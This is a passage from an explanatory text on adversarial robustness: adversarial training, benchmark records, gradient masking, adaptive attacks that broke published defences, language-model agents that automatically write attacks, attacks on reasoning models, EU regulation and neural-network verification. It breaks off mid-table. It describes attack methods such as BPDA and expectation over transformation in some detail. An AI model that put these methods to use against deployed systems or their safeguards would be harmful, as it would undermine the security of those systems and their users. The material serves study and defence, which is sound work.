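If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that the number of features sometimes rises instead. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features according to how much each one contributes. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

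F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 10 when ten features are equally active, but about 1.6 when one feature accounts for 91% of the activation and nine others for 1% each. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition.

The result depended on how hard the task was for the network. Adversarial training as much as doubled F when a network had to distinguish only two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Networks with only eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, but late layers gained up to four times as many, and the gains were larger in wider networks.

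Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without spare capacity has to drop some. This may partly reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis. Separating 1,000 ImageNet classes is much harder than separating ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet may have little capacity to spare. The two groups also used different measures, reconstruction error and F, which needn't change together.

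The conflicting results show that fewer features don't always mean more robustness. Interference could still be a cause, because a network could store more features but arrange them to interfere less with one another. Bereska and colleagues counted features but didn't measure interference directly. Their count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and they treat it as a way to compare networks, not as a literal number of features. Some of their results remain unexplained, such as cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

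The controlled experiments therefore show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't necessary. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet it misclassified 99% of the attacked digits. No one has shown that superposition is the main cause in deployed networks, where tilted boundaries and brittle patterns in the data may also contribute. To find out how much superposition contributes, researchers would need a way to reduce interference in a large network without changing its training data or accuracy, and then measure robust accuracy again.

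## How far can training remove the weakness?

Ordinary training rewards a network for relying on brittle patterns. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training images to fool the network and trains it to classify them correctly. This has made image classifiers far more robust, but mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### Training on the worst case

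Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J(θ, x, y) small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum over δ is the attack, and the minimum over θ is the training. If a developer could bring this quantity close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget would fool the network. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, however, so developers use PGD to approximate it. One training step typically runs as follows:

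1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Add random noise within the budget to each image.
3. Take ten PGD steps to raise the loss, while holding the weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. Discard the perturbations. The weights have changed, so the next step needs new ones.

For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem shows that the weight gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that also lowers the maximum loss. Without this guarantee, reducing the loss for one perturbation could raise it for another, and training might make no progress. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

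Adversarial training requires a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks using the fast gradient sign method with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that method produces but had no robustness to PGD. Small digit classifiers trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

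Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the attack takes up most of the compute in adversarial training. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and a backward pass that needs about as much compute as two forward passes, for a total of three. An attack step needs only the gradient for the image, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and ten attack steps take the equivalent of 20. Adding the weight update brings the total to 23, nearly eight times the compute of an ordinary step. Bartoldson and colleagues used a popular variant called TRADES, which also compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image and takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes, or nine times the compute of an ordinary step.

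Longer training can also make the network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical run in which robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell as training continued. The network was fitting the attacked training images in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. More training images should reduce this problem, and the most robust CIFAR-10 networks have learned from tens or hundreds of millions of images that other models generated.

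### The current records

The table gives the best results on RobustBench as of spring 2026. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but has 100 classes. The budget for ImageNet is half the budget for the two CIFAR sets.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

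Ordinary networks score zero under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so adversarial training clearly works. Results have also improved substantially since Mądry and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 network, which scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, almost 30 percentage points below the record. Still, the best network fails under attack on more than a quarter of the images in CIFAR-10, a small task with ten classes.

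*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure for CIFAR-10, listing a network with 93.60% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust. This is the record-holding network from Bartoldson and colleagues with the addition of MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the activations. The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. Versions of Auto-PGD adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%, slightly less than the original network scores. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench now gives MeanSparse 42.25% instead of 44.78%. On ImageNet, Bunzel gives it 62.12%, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists it at 58.92%, in third place.

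The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024. Newer papers often report gains on smaller networks, which take less compute to train. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a module that rescales its activations. The network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 49.12% to 58.66%, but under AutoAttack it rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from making PGD less effective, and an attack adapted to the module might also reduce the three-point gain under AutoAttack.

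### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with several ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar network design | Against exactly the same design |
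|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because that model often also has a better design. The last column isolates the effect best, but it covers only ten models for CIFAR-100 and nine for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget. Bunzel also took the ordinary models' accuracies from published work, so differences in training methods may account for part of every gap.

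The averages include many older models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. They make about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images, because the ordinary model gets only 0.5% of them wrong. The gap is smaller between models of the same design. The WideResNet-28-10 network reaches about 96% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Its most robust version on RobustBench reaches 92.16%, so its errors on unaltered images nearly double, while its accuracy under attack rises from zero to 67.73%.

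Whether this is a good trade depends on how often people attack the model. If attacks are rare, an operator may lose more from the additional everyday errors than from the attacks. Adversarial training should also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat if brittle features help to predict labels, because it teaches the network to do without them.

### Would more computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether developers had simply trained too little. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula for the loss:

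L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula led to better training. According to the formula, the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run, with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the current record of 73.71%.

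The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024. This is up to a billion times the computation used to set the record, and far beyond anything the researchers could test. The forecast also assumes today's network designs and training methods, and a better method could change every constant in the formula. It is therefore a strong argument against relying on scale alone, but not a proof that 90% is the limit.

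### When the attack really changes the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated where a limit near 90% might come from by looking at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked images and then the originals. They got about 64% of the attacked images right on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

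The researchers also gave the attacked images to GPT-4, which got 44% of them right. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels. For 39% of those, most of the people made the same error as the network, because the picture now appeared to show a different object. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

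The study was small, with three participants, all from the research team. Some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack. But on average the participants did 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack caused much of the difficulty.

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any one value, so it is the same for 3,072 changes that look like faint static and 3,072 changes of the same size that together blend an animal into the background. The second kind can change the correct label even within a budget of 8/255, which researchers had treated as too small to do so.

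An attacker fools an ordinary network by adding what looks like static. A robust network is largely unaffected by static, so the attacker has to alter what the picture shows, within the same limit ε on the size of the change. Whether a given ε preserves the correct label therefore depends partly on the network under attack, and a value that seemed small enough in 2017 can be too large for a network trained in 2024.

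Therefore, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for this test. Without the 727 invalid images, the best network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The network is closer to human performance than its leaderboard score indicates, but it is still about 17 points behind. Robust networks also give attackers a new tool, because perturbations computed on them can mislead people.

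### Perturbations that training left out

Adversarial training covers only the perturbations over which the developer maximizes the loss. Training with ε = 8/255 doesn't include switching a few pixels from black to white or adding a bright sticker in the corner of a picture. The network may learn to withstand some of these changes, but the training doesn't ensure it. The network can fail even against the same kind of perturbation if it is larger. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ε = 0.3 that kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at that ε, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the attack's ε slightly.

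Croce and colleagues tested four networks, with no attacker involved, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unusually bad case. Adversarial training helps on average across all the common distortions in the collection that includes the fog pictures, such as noise and blur. One ℓ∞-trained network on the leaderboard scores 82.82% across these distortions, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary one.

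Average robustness can mislead, because attackers can choose the case a model handles worst. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and other kinds of change, and reports that worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below the average. This is a single result from an independent researcher, but it agrees in direction with a 2023 benchmark that Talluri cites. That benchmark ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models, and the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most effective attack. How serious this is depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, because a large enough change defeats any classifier.

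A developer can train against several kinds of perturbation at once, but has to know about each kind in advance and run an attack for each. Three ten-step attacks per image would take more than 60 forward passes' worth of computation, over 20 times as much as ordinary training.

### Does greater capability help?

Size alone doesn't make an image classifier robust, since large networks with ordinary training still score zero under attack. Newer commercial models aren't consistently safer either, as the transfer attacks on successive Claude models showed.

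The Go program KataGo, which is freely available and plays far above the level of the best people, provides a more demanding test. An opponent can't perturb its input, but can use legal moves to reach positions that hardly ever occur in normal games. The case therefore shows how a very capable system handles strange inputs, but provides little evidence about its sensitivity to small changes.

In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the strategy and won with it unaided. KataGo lost less often when it searched more moves ahead,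 but the weakness remained.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against the updated program, and the best won 91% of games. The researchers also tried alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. New opponents still won 81% of games against the first version and 78% against the second. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

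Go should be one of the easier domains in which to remove such a weakness, because the rules are fixed, every finished game has a clear winner, and the program can generate as many practice games as computing power allows. Retraining protected KataGo against the attacks used in training, but it didn't give the program a general way to evaluate rings of stones. Similarly, training a classifier against perturbations limited by one norm may not protect it against those limited by another.

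Scale seems to help once developers train for robustness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied language models of many sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Without safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, although each example took more compute to process. At the sizes they tested, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did, but the trends suggested that very large models might eventually reverse this.

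Letting a model reason for longer can help even without adversarial training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in various ways while giving them more time to think. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, but there were exceptions, including requests where it was unclear what the rules allowed. They also found ways to attack the reasoning itself, by getting a model to think too little or to reason unproductively.

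Longer reasoning is most likely to help when the model has evidence of the attack, such as a suspicious instruction in a document. A perturbed image can leave the model without that evidence. If the vision encoder represents a cat as a dog, the model may reason carefully and still conclude that the image shows a dog.

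## Why can testing before deployment not rule the weakness out?

Developers usually test a network trained to resist attacks by attacking it and counting the errors. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check, but a failed one shows only that the attack found nothing with the settings and computation used. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one way past the defence.

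### How much a test can cover

Trying every allowed change would show whether the weakness is present, but there are far too many to try. If each colour value in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels can change by up to 8/255 of its full range, the picture has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. A billion computers, each testing a billion versions every second since the Big Bang, would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ by now, or roughly one in every 10³⁷⁴⁴.

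Testing random perturbations can't rule out adversarial examples, even though a factory can judge a large batch of screws from a random sample. If a million randomly chosen perturbations all leave the network's answer unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a million of all possible perturbations change it. That fraction could still include more than 10³⁷⁷⁴ adversarial examples, and an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

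Random testing can miss a weakness that an attacker finds easily, as the linear model with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 shows. It gave a picture of a cat a score of −0.5, where a positive score means "dog". If a tester moves every value by 8/255 and tosses a coin for each direction, the score turns positive about once in 10¹⁹⁰ tries. Yet more than 10⁷³⁰ of the possible patterns of changes fool the model, and an attacker who knows the weights can work one out immediately.

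Testers therefore have to search for errors as an attacker would, and the robust accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on the true value. Even AutoAttack, the standard attack suite, misses some errors. Talluri cites a newer attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

### How a defence can hide the slope

Some defences make the search for adversarial examples fail without removing the errors. Most strong attacks follow the gradient to find an adversarial example, so they fail if the gradient no longer points towards one. Researchers call this gradient masking.

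Suppose a developer adds a final step to the linear model that rounds the score to the nearest thousandth. The model's answers barely change, but its score now changes in tiny jumps and is flat between them. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD fails, and a tester might report that the model is robust. But the perturbation that worked before the rounding still makes the model answer "dog".

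An attacker who knows about the rounding can simply ignore it when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the complete model forwards, but replaces the awkward step with a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. If a step g returns almost the same image it receives, as many noise filters do, the attacker can treat it as if it changed nothing:

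∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

A defence can also hide the slope by randomly altering each picture before classifying it. Suppose the true slope for each input value is still +0.01 or −0.01, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single measurement then has the correct sign only 54% of the time. If the errors are independent, a one-step attack based on it raises the cat picture's score from −0.5 to only about −0.42. Averaging 400 measurements reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.005 and gets 98% of the signs right, so the same attack raises the score to about 0.42. This averaging method is called expectation over transformation, and attackers also use it for printed stickers.

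A defence can also hide the gradient if it processes a picture through many repeated steps, because the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large when calculated back through those steps to the input.

Developers can mask gradients without meaning to. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence whose code took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable. Removing them was enough to break the defence. Masking can also occur in a model with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), researchers trained ordinary networks to read marks on ballots and found that, for some networks, the confidence scores were so high that the computer rounded the gradients to zero.

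Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that can't see the gradients does better than one that can.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.

The last sign is especially clear, because an attacker with no limit on how much the image can change could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. But a defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients.

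### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't push accuracy below what the designers had reported.

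One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with ramps when calculating gradients and reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained their network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one. In their own tests, perturbations transferred from a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack had, which was a sign that the white-box attack was weak.

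These failures changed how researchers tested defences. By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences from three leading conferences and circumvented them all. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth didn't reply to the first message.

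The table compares the accuracy measured in earlier tests with the accuracy under a stronger adaptive attack. All rows use a perturbation budget of about 8/255, but the images and networks differ.

| Defence | Earlier test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (2018) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more probable pixel values (2018) | 46% | 9% |
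| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (2020) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere (2024) | 61.8% | 10.9% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers deliberately made the network's output jump at tiny changes to the input, to deprive attackers of a useful gradient. They tested it with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, which smoothed out the jumps. AutoAttack had left a network with this defence at 18.50%, so even the standard suite had missed many errors.

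Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added noise to each picture and flagged the picture if the class scores changed unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that gave the attacked picture the same scores as an ordinary picture from a different class. After they also made the scores stable under noise, the detector caught none of the attacked pictures. The designers had noticed a peculiarity of existing attacks, such as very high confidence in the wrong class, but new attacks didn't need to share it.

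Many of the original tests had similar flaws. Some stopped after too few steps or reused, without adapting it, an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Others tried to raise a loss that didn't reliably indicate success, or attacked every part of a complicated defence when one part was decisive. Tramèr and colleagues corrected these flaws using existing techniques. They concluded that the tests had been poorly designed, and that every defence needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

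A good result in the designers' own test is weak evidence that a defence works until someone else has attacked it. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were peer-reviewed, and most of their designers had tried to break them. These defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas and aren't a random sample, so their failure doesn't prove that every future defence will fail.

### Recent defences and recent mistakes

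The defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers from several layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its method of combining answers masked the gradients. They computed perturbations on a version that took a simple average instead, then used them on the real defence. When they also used more steps and averaged over the randomness, robust accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures fell to about 11%. So a defence can be weak even when perturbations computed on it often look like the class the attacker wanted, as they do with truly robust networks. That resemblance was part of the reason this defence had seemed promising.

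Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack on a problem with a known answer. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. This kind of test can expose a weak attack before anyone has invented a better one.

Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the same study reported results from perturbations ten times the permitted size, because each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output. The defence's designer found the bug. The corrected study saves the attacked images and evaluates them with a separate program, which is a sensible rule for any safety test.

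Researchers have also put much hope in diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and any perturbation. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) gives two reasons why the defense looked stronger than it was. First, earlier attacks had computed the gradients incorrectly. Rounding had probably caused some of them to use slightly different time steps in the forward and backward calculations. Second, most tests had purified each attacked picture only once, although the result varies from one run to the next.

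A single run is weak evidence of how well a defence withstands an attacker who can try again. If each purification has a 20% chance of ending in an error, ten submissions of the same picture give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and accounted for repeated attempts, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies helped, but smooth perturbations spread over many neighbouring pixels still brought accuracy close to zero. These perturbations were constrained by a limit on visible difference instead of the usual norm, so this last result doesn't mean that the defence fails completely within 8/255.

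Newer purifiers have done better so far. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two older ones fall to 0.0% under the smooth attack, but reports that its own method remains substantially more robust. In *Keep It Real* (2025), which tests defences based on image compression, one method collapsed under adaptive attacks, while two that produce more realistic pictures lost little accuracy. Both results come from the researchers' own tests, which have often proved unreliable in this field. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) identifies a flaw in BPDA, a common adaptive attack. In its simplest form, BPDA treats the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures considerably. The resulting gradient is wrong, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

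Researchers have found a similar pattern in defences for language models, where tests against fixed lists of harmful prompts tend to overstate the protection.

### When AI agents design the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language-model agents can write such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images to fool the defence. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original level. The benchmark has 24 defences that experts had rewritten as exercises and 51 implementations of defences from research papers.

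The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the research defences. The exercises were therefore a poor guide to an agent's ability to attack real code.

An earlier version of the study recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form and computed gradients through 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13, and its repeated attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures happened before it had a working model to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Carlini and colleagues report that even giving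 an agent the published paper that had broken a defence hardly helped. An agent may therefore fail because the code is difficult to work with, not because the defence is robust.

These figures only cover models up to 2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents, including one running Claude Opus 4.6, that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms for language models. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 published ones, mainly by combining and tuning known ideas. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. The researchers argue that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated search. That seems reasonable, since most broken defences failed once someone carefully applied known techniques.

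Automation lets developers who don't employ specialists afford careful testing. In the earlier version of AutoAdvExBench, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Attackers who have obtained a model's weights benefit from the same low price. A developer who runs the best available agent before release may find the errors that an attacker with the same agent would find. But the attacker can also wait a year and use a better agent on the same weights, one that the developer could not have tested with before release.

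### What deployers have to show

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifetime. They must be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses to change what they do. The article names adversarial examples and requires providers, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use them.

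These duties don't apply yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards. Once the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standards meets the corresponding duties.

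In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology names three kinds of defence that have held up against attack: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. It also warns that the first two reduce accuracy and the third needs a great deal of computation.

A provider can meet some of these demands with ordinary evidence, such as records showing that it trained against attacks, monitors suspicious inputs and has a plan for responding to them. Resilience is harder to demonstrate. A test might show that attacks with full access to the model and a budget of 8/255 left 70% of the test images correctly classified. That doesn't establish that accuracy will stay at 70% under the next attack, or that the system withstands kinds of change that nobody tried. Because of the word "appropriate",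 Article 15 doesn't require the impossible, but it also doesn't specify which attacks a provider must run, at what budget or with how much effort.

If the standards set a fixed list of attacks, the tests would be easy to run and audit, but a provider could pass them with a defence that merely masks its gradients. "Ensemble everything everywhere", for example, did well under AutoAttack. A standard that requires independent testers to design their own attack, with access to the weights and code, would catch more of these defences. The tests would also need repeating, because Article 15 covers a system's whole lifetime and a new attack can lower its robust accuracy even if the system has not changed.

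## Can a network be proved to resist small perturbations?

Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation of a given input within a given budget changes the model's answer. For a linear model, computing one takes a single multiplication. The linear cat-or-dog model with 3,072 weights failed at 8/255. If an attacker may change each value by at most 4/255, the cat picture's score of −0.5 can rise by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.48. The score therefore stays negative and the answer stays "cat" for every allowed picture, including those no attack would try.

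### Exact verification

Deep networks are harder to verify because each of their ReLUs can be either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). An exact verifier determines whether any input within the budget gets a different answer. If the verifier fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can check that case. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

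*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that fixes a ReLU's state only when it has to. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whose states can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, but the verifier could ignore many of these combinations. It proved, for example, that certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

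Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network once. But nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a counterexample or shows that none exists, and such a method could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check one condition:

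y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C)).

For each condition, the result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, and the verifier has to determine whether the total can reach n. Extra ReLUs restrict the inputs to values close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast verification of many useful networks.

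### Interval bounds by hand

A cheaper method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

- z = 10x₁ − 10x₂
- h₁ = ReLU(z)
- h₂ = ReLU(z − 1)
- score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

The original input is x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.2, and a positive score means "dog". With ε = 0.1, the bounds follow layer by layer:

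1. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The lowest z is 10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6 = −2, and the highest is 2.
3. So h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
4. The lowest score is 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8.

Because −0.8 is negative, the method can't certify the input, even though the input is safe. If z is negative, both hidden units are off and the score is 0.2, and if z is positive, h₁ is at least as large as h₂, so the score is at least 0.2. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires z to be at most 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires z to be 2. No input produces both. In a deep network, this looseness can grow with every layer.

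### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between units. In the example, h₂ is never above 0.25z + 0.5 when z is between −2 and 2. For h₁, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the verifier uses gradients to search for a good α. With α = 1, the lower bound on the score is −1.8. With α = 0.25, the best value, the terms in z cancel and the bound rises to −0.3, which is still too low to prove that the network resists the perturbation.

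The next step is branch and bound, which splits the problem in two according to whether a ReLU is on or off:

- If z ≤ 0, both hidden units are off and the score is exactly 0.2.
- If z ≥ 0, h₁ equals z, and the line above h₂ tightens to 0.5z. The score is then at least z − 0.5z + 0.2, which is never below 0.2.

Both branches are safe, so one split certifies the input, with two cases to check instead of the four that two ReLUs could require. If a branch stays undecided, the verifier splits it again. The β in the name refers to an efficient way to include these on-or-off conditions in the bounds. In the worst case, the number of branches still doubles with each ReLU, so verifiers run with a time limit.

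### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and comparable hardware. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers had built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

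| Problems | Weights per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
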